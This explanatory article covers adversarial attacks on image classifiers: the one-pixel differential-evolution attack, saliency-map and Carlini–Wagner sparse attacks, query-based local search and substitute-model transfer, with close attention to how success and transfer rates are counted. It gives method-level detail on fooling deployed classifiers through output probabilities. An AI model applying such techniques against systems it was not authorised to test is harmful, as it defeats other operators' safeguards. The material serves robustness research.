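# One-pixel and sparse adversarial perturbations found by evolutionary search, and the evidence on whether they transfer

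## What few-pixel attacks and transfer are

A few-pixel attack changes a handful of pixels in a picture so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, mislabels it. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed only one pixel. They found it with differential evolution, a search that builds new candidates from differences between existing ones and needs only the classifier's output probabilities. Other researchers have since tried changing more pixels and using other searches. Far fewer have tested for transfer, which occurs when a picture altered to fool one classifier also fools another.

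### Probabilities, margins and adversarial examples

A colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually on a scale from 0 to 255. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and ship, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 numbers. A neural network turns these numbers into one raw score per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Researchers treat these values as class probabilities, and the label is the class with the highest one (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*).

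Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat scores of 0.55 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.05 for all other classes combined. The margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score, here 0.15. If altering the picture changes the scores to 0.44 for cat and 0.50 for dog, the margin becomes −0.06 and the predicted label is wrong. Some papers compute the margin from logits, as *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) does, which changes its size but not its sign. Images on which two classes tie for first place form the decision boundary. If we treat every possible CIFAR-10 image as a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, the boundary divides that space into regions with one label each.

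An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model mislabels it. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, and in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. Attacks often fail, so Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, call the output of an attack a "candidate" until the model has mislabeled it. This distinction matters when counting adversarial examples.

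### One large change or many small ones

Researchers measure how far an altered image is from the original in several ways. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one colour value. The L0 count is the number of pixels that differ, regardless of how much. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes. Turning one red pixel cyan changes all three values, but the L0 count is 1. A paper that counts colour values instead of pixels can report a figure up to three times as large for the same image.

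A sparse perturbation is a change confined to a few pixels, each of which may change a great deal. Su and colleagues wrote the search for one as an optimisation problem. Let $x$ be the original image, $e$ the change that the attacker adds, and $f_{adv}$ the probability that the network gives to a chosen wrong class. The attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{e}\; f_{adv}(x+e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|e\|_0 \le k,$$

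where $k$ is the pixel budget, the largest number of pixels that the attack may change. For the one-pixel attack $k = 1$. (The 2017 paper prints the constraint as "less than $d$" with $d = 1$, which taken literally would forbid any change. In their survey, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, restate it with a limit of at most one.) An attacker who does not care which wrong label comes out can minimise the true class's probability instead.

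A one-pixel attack on a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions to choose from and about 16.8 million colours at each, which gives roughly 17 billion candidates. Testing all of them is possible in principle, but five-pixel attacks have about $10^{49}$ candidates, too many to test. In practice, a search tests only a tiny sample even for one pixel, so a failed search does not prove that no one-pixel change would cause a misclassification.

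The more common kind of attack is dense, meaning it changes every pixel by a small amount. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made a large network mislabel photographs by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change no one can see. The one-pixel attack changes a single pixel by any amount. The two kinds of change can have nearly the same L2 length. On the 0–255 scale, turning one pixel from black to white has an L2 length of 442, and shifting all 3,072 values in a 32×32 color image by 8 has a length of 443.

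Changing one pixel drastically and changing every pixel slightly are not equally powerful against every model. In a hypothetical classifier whose margin is a weighted sum of the image's 3,072 numbers, with weights of equal size, shifting every number by 8 in the harmful direction lowers the margin by 24,576 times the weight. The worst possible change to one pixel lowers it by at most 765 times the weight, about a thirty-second as much. So when a single pixel does flip a label, either the picture was already near the boundary or the network responds much more strongly to some pixels than to others. Su and colleagues suggested that their result may make an older explanation of adversarial examples, that many small changes add up, unnecessary, but this follows only if a drastic change to one pixel counts as a small perturbation.

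Their geometric picture treats a grey image with three pixels as a point in three-dimensional space. Changing one pixel moves the point along a line parallel to one of the axes, and changing two moves it within a plane parallel to two of them. A dense attack searches a small box or ball around the point in all directions, while a one-pixel attack can move the point any distance, but only along one of the three lines. In a colour image, each pixel has three values instead of one, so each line becomes a three-dimensional slice, and a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 of these slices to search.

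### What the attacker can see, and what the attack is after

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sorted attacks by the information they use. White-box attacks use the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to a slight change in each input number. Score-based attacks use only the output probabilities or logits, and decision-based attacks use only the final label. Both score-based and decision-based attacks learn by querying the model, where one query is one evaluation of the model on one candidate image. Many authors, including Yuan and colleagues, call both types "black-box".

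The one-pixel attack is score-based, meaning that its search uses a class probability as the fitness value for ranking candidates. Probabilities are more useful to the search than labels alone because they can show that a failed candidate came closer than the last one, while the label stays the same until the image crosses the decision boundary. Brendel and colleagues designed an attack that needs only labels. It starts from an image that already has a different label, such as random noise, and moves along the boundary towards the original. Su and colleagues called their own method "semi-black-box", which is fair because it needs probabilities and many deployed systems return only a label.

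Attacks also differ in their goal. A fixed-budget attack seeks the strongest effect within a set amount of change, and a minimum-norm attack seeks the smallest change that alters the label; *AttackBench* (2024) defines both formally. One run of a minimum-norm attack covers every budget, because researchers can count afterwards how many images changed label with no more than one, five or twenty pixels altered. The size of the change it finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) explains, because a better search might have found a smaller one. Researchers still use this division for sparse attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) classifies two gradient-based methods, SparseFool and sigma-zero, as minimum-norm and Sparse-PGD as fixed-budget.

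A minimum-norm attack tends to end near the decision boundary, because going further would only make the perturbation larger. The one-pixel attack has a fixed budget, but it may also end near the boundary, because Su and colleagues stopped the search in their main CIFAR-10 experiments as soon as the wrong class's probability passed 50%.

Success rate and robust accuracy both measure how well an attack works. The success rate is the share of attacked images whose label changes, so interpreting it requires knowing which images are in the denominator. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly both before and under attack, so a lower value means a stronger attack. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack flips 27 of those, the success rate is 30% of the correctly classified images and robust accuracy is 63%. If the 10 images that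 the model got wrong before the attack are also counted as successes, the success rate becomes 37% of all 100 images.

### When an altered image meets a second model

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) defines transferability as the property that some examples made to mislead one model also mislead another. The attacker makes the example against the source model, and the same altered picture is then shown to the receiving model. The receiving model may be the same type as the source, with different training data or starting weights, or it may be another type, such as a decision tree instead of a neural network.

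Transfer matters for security because an attacker can train a substitute model, attack it, and send the resulting image to a system they have never queried. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a public contest, gives success rates from a few per cent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that the decision boundaries of the networks they tested lined up fairly well, which helps explain why an image that crosses one network's boundary may also cross another's. They also found that examples with very small changes fooled the model they were made for but transferred poorly. This would be expected if the boundaries roughly agree without coinciding, since an image that has barely crossed the first may not have reached the second. Carlini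 and Wagner proposed testing transfer with high-confidence examples, which lie well past the boundary. Liu and colleagues studied dense changes, and it is not obvious that their findings hold for a one-pixel change, which can move an image a long way but only along three axes, the pixel's red, green and blue values.

### Two ways of counting

Kurakin and colleagues reported transfer in two ways. The transfer rate is the share of examples fooling the source model that also fool the receiving model. The error rate is the share of all candidates that the receiving model gets wrong, whether or not they fool the source model. The transfer rate suits an attacker who can test pictures on the source model first and discard the failures, while the error rate suits one who alters every available picture and sends them all.

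In this invented example, an attacker alters 100 pictures that the source model classifies correctly, and 30 of the altered pictures fool it. The attacker then shows all 100 altered pictures to a receiving model, which had misclassified 12 of the originals and still misclassifies those 12 after the alteration.

| Result on the source model | Receiving model wrong before and after | Receiving model right before, wrong after | Receiving model right before and after | Total |
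|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled | 4 | 2 | 24 | 30 |
| Not fooled | 8 | 1 | 61 | 70 |
| All pictures | 12 | 3 | 85 | 100 |

The transfer rate is (4 + 2) / 30, or 20%. The plain error rate is (12 + 3) / 100, or 15%. Both figures are correct, but they overstate the attack's effect because the receiving model made most of these mistakes before the attack. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only pictures that every model in the study classified correctly. Under that rule, 26 of the 30 successful examples remain and 2 of them transfer, so the rate falls to about 8%.

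The transfer rate and the error rate can differ as much in real measurements. Kurakin and colleagues reported a transfer rate of 13% and an error rate of 32% for one dense attack between two copies of the same network with different starting weights. Networks of that kind mislabel about 22% of untouched pictures, which probably accounts for much of the gap. For a cruder attack, the transfer rate was the higher of the two, at 56% against 52%, presumably because the attack failed on many pictures even against the source model and those failures lowered the error rate.

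Papers also count transfer in other ways. Liu and colleagues report the share of examples that the second model still classifies correctly, so a low number in their tables means good transfer. For targeted attacks, they check whether the second model gives the wrong label that the attacker chose, which is a much harder test. For sparse attacks, *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that earlier attacks of its type kept to the pixel budget only on average over a dataset, and so could change more pixels in difficult pictures. It counts a transfer as a success only if that one picture is within the budget.

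### A method that works again is not an image that transfers

Su and colleagues attacked three networks trained on CIFAR-10, found successful one-pixel changes on each, and wrote of the attack's "generalized effectiveness" across network structures. They ran a separate search against each network, so these results are not evidence of transfer.

A search that succeeds separately on two networks doesn't show that its adversarial images transfer between them. Suppose the search makes network A label a photograph of a dog as a cat by turning a pixel near the ear yellow, then makes network B misclassify the same photograph by turning a pixel in the background blue. Testing transfer would mean showing the yellow-pixel image to B and the blue-pixel image to A. Each network might label the other's image correctly, so without that test the transfer rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

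Transfer studies usually report results in a grid, with a row for each source model and a column for each receiving model. The diagonal shows how well each attack worked on the model it was made for, and the other cells show how well it transferred to other models. The one-pixel results of 2017 cover only the diagonal, so they don't measure transfer.

The word "generalize" is used in more than one sense. The 2018 contest report says that adversarial examples "generalize between different models", meaning that they transfer. A universal perturbation is one fixed change meant to fool a model on many different images. It generalizes in the sense that the same change works across images, and it may or may not also transfer between models.

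The difference between rerunning the search on a second network and reusing a picture that transfers matters in practice, particularly for a score-based attack. The attacker needs to submit a transferable picture only once, but rerunning the search requires the second network's probabilities for thousands of candidate pictures.

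## Before the one-pixel attack, 2013 to 2017

Research on adversarial examples for image-classifying neural networks began in 2013 with dense changes. Carlini and Wagner credit the discovery of these examples to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who used a general-purpose optimiser to look for the smallest change, in L2 distance, that would give a picture a chosen wrong label. That search was slow, and in 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. It uses the gradient to find whether raising or lowering each number in the image would increase the network's error, then shifts every number by the same amount, ε, in the direction that does. By the end of 2016, three groups had also built attacks that leave most pixels unchanged.

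### The saliency map attack

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues described an attack that requires the network's structure and weights but not its training data. From these the attacker computes the Jacobian, a table of how much each class's output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. For a 28 by 28 greyscale digit and ten classes, the table has 784 rows and 10 columns.

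A pixel is useful to the attacker if brightening it raises the chosen wrong class $t$ and lowers the other classes taken together. With $F_j$ for the output of class $j$ and $x_i$ for the brightness of pixel $i$, the pixel's saliency is

$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

if the first derivative is positive and the sum is negative, and zero otherwise.

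Few pixels pass both tests alone, so the attack scores pairs, adding the two pixels' derivatives before multiplying. In an example from the paper, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the wrong class and 0.1 for the others combined, and it fails because the others rise. A second pixel has −0.5 and −6, and it fails because the wrong class falls. Together they have 4.5 and −5.9, which passes. (The example only works with logits. Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever one class gains the others must lose, and the second test would be redundant.)

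In each round, the attack computes the Jacobian, turns the best pair of pixels up to full brightness, removes them from the search and checks the label. It stops when the network gives the chosen wrong label, when it reaches a limit on the number of pixels, or when no pixels remain. On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, 97.10% of attempts to turn a digit into a chosen other digit succeeded, changing 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. In the examples that Papernot and colleagues illustrated, the number of changed pixels ranges from 2 (0.26%), which means a single pair was enough to change the label, to 108 (13.78%).

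### Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack

The saliency map attack starts with the original image and changes pixels two at a time, never undoing a change. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack instead starts by allowing every pixel to change, then removes pixels from that set until the attack no longer works.

Each round runs their L2 attack, which uses gradients to find a small dense change that produces the chosen wrong label. The attacker then estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying its change by the gradient at that pixel. The pixel that contributed least is returned to its original value and frozen there. The L2 attack runs again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution to save time, and the rounds continue until the L2 attack fails. The result is the last successful image. It may not change the fewest pixels possible, because freezing a different pixel early on might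 have led to a smaller set. Freezing the pixel that had changed least, without using the gradient, gave L0 counts about 1.5 times as high.

When the target was a randomly chosen wrong digit on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, while two versions of the saliency map attack changed 45 and 56. These are certainly pixel counts, because MNIST is greyscale. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 13 for the L0 attack and 58 and 110 for the saliency map attacks, but these figures may count individual colour values instead of whole pixels. The saliency map attack treats a pixel's red, green and blue values separately, and Carlini and Wagner relaxed their whole-pixel rule when comparing against such attacks. They did not label the CIFAR-10 column with the count they used.

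Only the L0 attack could handle ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. An ImageNet picture at the size tested has about 268,000 colour values, so scoring every pair of them would take around $2^{36}$ (69 billion) operations in each round. The L0 attack succeeded on every picture, changing an average of 48 of the 89,401 pixels when the attacker could take the easiest of 100 sampled wrong classes, and 410 when the wrong class was chosen at random.

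Another comparison suggests that the saliency map attack changed more than necessary. Starting from a completely black image, it produced shapes that people could recognise as the target digit for 0, 2, 3 and 5. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own attacks, none of the digits were recognisable, although the network still gave the chosen labels.

### Random pixels and local search

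Both of these attacks need gradients. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) attacked networks without using gradients. They began by asking whether changing one pixel could cause a misclassification.

Their first experiment involved almost no search. They picked a random pixel in a correctly classified picture, replaced each of its colour values with a fixed number $p$ (keeping the original sign, since the images were normalised to include negative values), and checked the label. They repeated this for up to half as many trials as the picture had pixels. With $p = 100$ on CIFAR-10, almost 80% of the pixels they tried changed the label. This is a share of pixels, not of pictures, and such large values can fall outside the valid image range. The result therefore shows that the networks were very sensitive to extreme inputs,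 but not how often a valid one-pixel change would work. They also found one-pixel examples with $p = 1$, including a cat classified as a dog and a car classified as a truck.

Their second method, a greedy local search, uses single-pixel changes as probes and always produces a valid picture:

1. Choose a tenth of the pixel positions at random, about 102 in a CIFAR-10 picture.
2. Change each of those pixels on its own by a large amount, and record the probability that the network gives to the true class. Each probe costs one query.
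3. Take the five pixels whose probes lowered that probability most. In the picture itself, multiply their colour values by 1.5, and wrap any value that leaves the valid range round to the other end.
4. If the label is still correct, go back to step 2 with the pixels in small squares around the five just changed.

The search runs for at most 150 rounds, so it can change up to 750 pixels. Once a pixel is changed, it cannot be changed again for the next 30 rounds. The probes in step 2 may use impossible colours, but these colours never appear in the final picture. Each round after the first takes up to 500 queries. Random single-pixel testing is decision-based, while local search is score-based.

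The probes find some of the same pixels that gradients would have identified. On ImageNet, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan ranked pixels by gradient size and found that the top 10% contained more than 23% of the pixels that local search had chosen, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

On CIFAR-10, local search raised the error of four networks to about 98%. In the pictures it successfully attacked, it changed an average of 3.0% to 3.75% of the pixels, or 31 to 38 of 1,024. Su and colleagues later compared their one-pixel results with these. The error rate covers the whole test set, including pictures the networks misclassified before the attack. For a network called VGG, it rose from 19.79% to 97.98%. If the original mistakes stayed mistakes, the attack flipped about 97.5% of the correctly classified pictures, which is close to the final error rate. The gap is much larger on ImageNet,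 where the error of a 19-layer VGG network rose from 46.40% to 72.07%. Under the same assumption, the attack flipped only about 48% of the pictures that the network had classified correctly.

### Attacking through a substitute

Local search works without gradients by querying the attacked model about every picture. The alternative is to attack a substitute model and rely on the adversarial examples transferring to the target. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed transfer in their first work on adversarial examples, and Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used it to attack commercial services.

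The attacker sends a small set of pictures to the remote model, records the labels and trains a substitute network on the labelled pictures. To get more data, the attacker makes a new version of each picture by shifting its pixels slightly in the direction that most affects the substitute's output for the recorded label, then sends the new versions to the remote model for labelling. The set doubles each time, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. Random noise did not work as extra data. The attacker wants the substitute's decision boundaries to resemble the remote model's, but the substitute does not have to be very accurate. The attacker then runs a white-box attack on the substitute and sends the altered pictures to the remote model.

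Papernot and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted for them. When they started training their substitute model with 150 MNIST digits and used a fast-gradient change of 30% of the brightness range in every pixel, MetaMind's model mislabelled 84.24% of the altered digits. When they started with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, it mislabelled 78.72%, even though that substitute classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly. After 800 queries, models hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94%. Papernot and colleagues call these figures "transferability", but they are error rates, which include any digits the models would have mislabelled without the attack. MetaMind's model made mistakes on only about 5% of untouched digits, so the attack must account for most of its errors.

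The same approach worked with simpler models. In their other 2016 study, Papernot and colleagues found that neural networks and logistic regression could each serve as a substitute for every type of model they tried except decision trees.

### How saliency-map examples transferred

The substitute attack works with any white-box method, so Papernot and colleagues compared the saliency map attack with the fast gradient sign method. They trained nine substitutes with different structures for their own digit classifier and measured how often that classifier mislabelled the altered digits.

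The average error across the substitutes rose from 14.70% when the saliency map attack changed 7.14% of the pixels (56 of 784) to 55.53% when it changed 28.57% (224 pixels). The original attack stops as soon as the source model gives the wrong label, but for this test Papernot and colleagues made it continue until it had used the whole pixel budget. The extra pixels increased the substitute's confidence in the wrong label, which they expected to help with transfer. Reducing the change to each chosen pixel from the full range to 0.7 of it, with the number of pixels fixed at about 312, cut transfer by roughly half.

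To compare the two methods fairly, they matched the total amount of change (the L1 distance). By this measure, shifting every pixel by 0.4 of the range is equivalent to changing 40% of the pixels by the full range. At that size, which method transferred better depended on the substitute. With the fast-gradient method, the error ranged from 43.48% to 75.74% across substitutes.

This is early evidence that concentrating a change in fewer pixels does not by itself prevent transfer. But 40% of a digit's pixels is more than 300, around ten times as many as the saliency map attack needed to fool its own source model. Perturbations at the smallest reported budget, 56 pixels, already transferred poorly, and one-pixel or five-pixel attacks would change far fewer.

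### Confidence and transfer

Carlini and Wagner tested the effect of confidence directly. They wanted to break defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks resist attack, by making examples on an ordinary network and transferring them to a distilled one. Their L2 attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

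where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit for class $i$ on the altered image $x'$, and $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants. The penalty keeps falling until the wrong class's logit leads all the others by $\kappa$ (kappa). With $\kappa = 0$, their usual setting, the attack gains nothing by going past a tie. With $\kappa = 20$, softmax gives the wrong class a probability at least 485 million times that of any other class, so the image is well past the boundary.

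They trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training data, made adversarial examples on one and tested them on the other. As they raised $\kappa$ from 0, the transfer rate rose roughly linearly, levelling off near 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. When the second network was distilled, transfer reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$.

Transfer is relatively easy between two similar networks trained on handwritten digits, so the near-perfect rates probably would not hold for very different models or harder images. The upward trend is more useful because both models stayed the same while only the confidence setting $\kappa$ changed. But larger values of $\kappa$ also require larger changes to the image, so the experiment does not separate the effects of confidence and perturbation size.

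*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) summarises work by Liu and colleagues, who found that untargeted examples transfer easily but that targeted ones rarely keep their chosen wrong label on the second model. This applies to examples from the saliency map attack and Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which are all targeted.

### Few pixels or a second model

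Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan saw it as an advantage that local search doesn't rely on transfer, since an attacker who can query the target model directly doesn't need a substitute with matching decision boundaries. They also ran a short transfer experiment for the case where the attacker can query only a similar model. They changed the learning rate, filter sizes or number of layers of a CIFAR-10 network and found that between 25% and 43% of the adversarial images made on the original also fooled the modified versions. These images had roughly 30 to 40 changed pixels, a much smaller share of the picture than in the saliency-map test, but the modified networks were very similar to the original.

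Researchers studying sparse attacks mainly wanted to know how few pixels they had to change to fool a given network, and they stopped or trimmed the change once they succeeded. Those studying transfer wanted to know whether an attacker could fool a model without seeing inside it, and they could enlarge the change until it worked. Carlini and Wagner's paper included both an attack that changed very few pixels and a way to increase transfer, but they ran the transfer experiment only with the L2 attack.

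## How differential evolution finds the pixel, 2017

To fool a network with one pixel, an attacker has to choose a position and a colour. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan used local search to find positions and set the new colours by a fixed rule. Su and colleagues searched for both together using differential evolution (DE), which Rainer Storn and Kenneth Price had published in 1997 as a general way to optimise a function of several numbers.

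### Five numbers per candidate

A candidate in the one-pixel attack is a list of five numbers: the pixel's x and y coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. For example, (13, 8, 255, 0, 80) puts a pinkish-red pixel at column 13 of row 8. To score a candidate, the attacker makes the change on a copy of the original picture, runs the network on it and records one class probability as the candidate's fitness. The three-pixel and five-pixel versions use the same procedure with 15 and 25 numbers per candidate.

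The search begins with 400 random candidates. Their coordinates come from a uniform distribution, so every pixel is equally likely to be chosen. In a CIFAR-10 picture, the candidates cover about 330 different pixels, roughly a third of the total, and most of these pixels are tried in only one colour.

The starting colour values come from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127. About 32% of these values fall outside the valid range of 0 to 255, and about two thirds of the starting candidates have at least one invalid value. Su and colleagues do not explain how they handled these values. The simplest remedy is clipping, which replaces an invalid value with the nearest valid one. If they clipped, many starting pixels had one or more colours fully off or fully on. Some later searches test such extreme colours on purpose.

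### Making a child

In each round, or generation, the algorithm makes 400 new candidates, called children, one for each existing candidate. To make child number $i$, it picks three different candidates at random, numbered $r1$, $r2$ and $r3$, and combines them:

$$x_i(g+1) = x_{r1}(g) + F\,\big(x_{r2}(g) - x_{r3}(g)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the number of the current generation and $F$ is a scale factor, which Su and colleagues set to 0.5. The child therefore starts from the first candidate and moves by half the difference between the other two. Suppose the three candidates are

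- (10, 12, 200, 30, 40)
- (20, 8, 255, 0, 100)
- (14, 16, 55, 60, 20)

The second minus the third is (6, −8, 200, −60, 80), and half of that is (3, −4, 100, −30, 40). Adding it to the first gives (13, 8, 300, 0, 80). Red values cannot exceed 255, so clipping changes the child to (13, 8, 255, 0, 80). Coordinates can also fall outside the image and need a similar rule. The attacker must also round them to whole pixels, because halving an odd number gives a fraction.

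The latest version of the paper prints a plus sign between $x_{r2}$ and $x_{r3}$ instead of the minus used in standard DE. The follow-up study *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018) prints the plus again but describes the term as the "difference" between two candidates. The plus is almost certainly a misprint, because the search would not work well with it. It would turn the three candidates above into (27, 24, 355, 60, 100). More generally, the children's values would average twice those of the existing candidates, so a population centred on the middle of a 32-pixel-wide picture would produce children centred on its bottom-right corner, most of them outside the picture.

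With the minus sign, the step size adjusts itself. Two random positions in a CIFAR-10 picture are on average about ten pixels apart in each direction, so a typical step in the first generation is about five pixels horizontally and five vertically. If the candidates later gather around a few promising pixels, the differences between them shrink and so do the steps, without the attacker setting a schedule. Small steps are useful only if neighbouring pixels have similar effects on the network. The 2018 study suggests that effective pixels do lie in groups, but its evidence is how the search behaved, not a map of the pixels.

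### Leaving out crossover

Most versions of DE have another step, crossover, which mixes the child's numbers with those of the candidate it will compete against. If that candidate were (25, 30, 90, 200, 10), crossover could keep the candidate's position and take the child's colour, giving (25, 30, 255, 0, 80). Su and colleagues left this step out in 2017, so a child inherits nothing from the candidate it competes with unless that candidate is one of the three drawn at random.

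In their 2018 study, Su and colleagues tested the effects of crossover and the value of $F$, using a five-pixel attack that also penalised large colour changes. Against one CIFAR-10 network, the attack succeeded 72.29% of the time with almost no crossover and 72.06% with a lot of it. They concluded that an effective pixel depends on its position and colour together, so copying one without the other does not help. Raising $F$ from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the success rate from 70.63% to 72.00%, but also increased the average colour change from about 20 to 26 levels on the 0–255 scale.

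They attacked 500 pictures per network, so a difference of 1.4 percentage points is about seven pictures and could be due to chance. The tests provide no evidence that crossover or a different $F$ would have made the 2017 attack much more successful, although the penalty on colour changes makes the two attacks hard to compare directly.

### Child against parent

The algorithm then compares each child only with its parent, the candidate with the same number, and keeps the one with the better fitness. In a targeted attack on CIFAR-10, the fitness is the probability of the wrong class the attacker wants, and higher is better. In the untargeted attack on ImageNet, it is the probability of the true class, and lower is better.

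The following invented example shows one generation of an attack meant to make a network label a cat as a dog, with four candidates instead of 400. The child from the worked example is number 1.

| Number | Parent's dog probability | Child's dog probability | Survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.19 | Child |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.30 | Parent |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.11 | Parent |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.53 | Child |

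Child 2, with a probability of 0.30, is discarded while child 1, with 0.19, survives, because each child is compared only with its own parent. If the algorithm instead kept the best four of all eight candidates, it would keep 0.53, 0.41, 0.30 and 0.22 and discard the two weaker survivors. The one-to-one rule discards weak candidates more slowly, which keeps a wider variety of positions and colours in the population. Su and colleagues chose DE partly for this reason.

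### When the search stops

The search runs for at most 100 generations, but it can stop early. Su and colleagues used two stopping rules in different experiments.

In targeted attacks on a modified version of the CIFAR-10 test set from Kaggle, a data-science competition site, the search stopped once the chosen wrong class had a probability above 50%. A class above 50% must be the most probable, so stopping early always meant success. In the example above, child 4 would end the search. A candidate can also succeed without reaching 50%, for instance if dog has 0.45, cat has 0.40 and the other classes share the rest. The search would then continue looking for a higher dog probability.

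For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the search stopped once the true class's probability fell below 5%. This does not guarantee a wrong label, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the true class can still rank highest with much less than 5% if the network spreads its probability widely. Su and colleagues therefore compared the true class with the highest-scoring wrong class after the search ended. The rule can also keep a search going well after the label has changed. If the true class has 30% and a wrong class has 40%, the picture is already an adversarial example, but the search continues because 30% is above the threshold.

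They shortened the search for a later set of targeted attacks on the original CIFAR-10 test set, using 300 candidates and at most 50 generations, which cut the maximum number of children from 40,000 to 15,000. They said that targeted attacks took a long time and that previous ones had always succeeded in early generations.

### Searching without gradients

DE only has to determine which of two candidates has the better fitness. Su and colleagues pointed out that the attack can therefore work on networks without usable gradients, and on systems whose owners would not reveal enough to calculate the gradients. Since only the order matters, replacing every probability with its logarithm would not change the result of any comparison between parent and child.

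Choosing the position would be awkward for a gradient method in any case. A pixel's gradient doesn't directly show the effect of restoring that pixel and drastically changing the one beside it. The saliency map attack computes derivatives for every pixel, but a derivative measured at the original colour may poorly predict the effect of a change of 200 levels. DE tries the large change and records the network's output.

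Su and colleagues also expected DE to be less likely than gradient descent or greedy search to get stuck in a local optimum, a candidate that is better than everything near it but not the best overall. Suppose a yellow pixel by the cat's ear gives a dog probability of 0.30, and every small change to its position or colour lowers that probability. A search that only makes small improvements to one candidate stops there, even if a blue pixel in the background would give 0.60. DE has 400 candidates in different places and can make long jumps while they remain spread out, so it has more chances to find the blue pixel.

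This is a reasonable expectation but not a guarantee, because all the candidates can still gather around the wrong pixel, and then the differences between them become too small for a long jump. To check the search's progress, Su and colleagues plotted the true class's probability over 100 generations for a few dozen pictures. On some pictures it decreased smoothly, and on others it dropped suddenly between two generations. The average fell steadily, which they took as a sign that the evolution was working. But the fitness of the surviving candidates can never get worse, however poor the search, because a child replaces its parent only when it is better. Their comparison with random one-pixel changes, which succeeded less often, is better evidence that the evolution helps, though it doesn't test DE against a gradient method.

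An attacker can use any pixel that changes the label, even if it isn't the best one. Getting stuck therefore matters only if the search ends without finding such a pixel.

### The size of the search and its cost

A full DE search evaluates 400 children in each of 100 generations, or 40,000 in total. That is one for every 430,000 of the roughly 17 billion one-pixel changes possible in a CIFAR-10 picture. A computer that could classify 10,000 pictures a second would finish the search in four seconds but would need about 20 days to test every possible change to one picture.

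For ImageNet, Su and colleagues resized the images to 227×227 pixels, which gave about 50 times as many positions to search as in a CIFAR-10 image. They kept the same 400 candidates and 100 generations, so the starting population covered less than 1% of the pixels.

Most successful searches did not need the full 40,000 evaluations. The table shows the average number of evaluations Su and colleagues reported for producing an adversarial image. They counted evaluations as population size times generations, so dividing by the population size of 400 gives the number of generations. The last column gives the average change to each of the pixel's three colour values, on the 0–255 scale.

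| Network | Pictures | Average evaluations | Generations | Average colour change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 12,400 | 31 | 114 |
| All Convolutional Network | CIFAR-10 | 16,000 | 40 | 100 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 50 | 115 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 25,600 | 64 | 101 |

The colour changes are large because the fitness function does not penalise them. A bright pixel that raises the dog probability to 0.53 scores higher than a barely visible one that raises it to 0.52.

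These averages probably leave out failed searches, since a search that never meets its stopping rule uses all 40,000 evaluations. They are also averages per search, and Su and colleagues ran nine targeted searches on each Kaggle CIFAR-10 picture, one for each wrong class, to find out whether it could be given any wrong label. Those nine searches could take up to 360,000 evaluations. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could run one untargeted search instead.

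The averages also suggest that the shorter searches on the original CIFAR-10 pictures may have stopped too early. If successful searches against VGG16 took 50 generations on average, some must have taken more than 50, and a 50-generation limit would have counted those as failures. If the average includes failed searches, the successful ones were quicker and this problem is smaller. Su and colleagues said they deliberately kept the numbers of candidates and generations low to imitate a real attacker, and they expected that raising either would increase the success rates.

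### How common code differs from the paper

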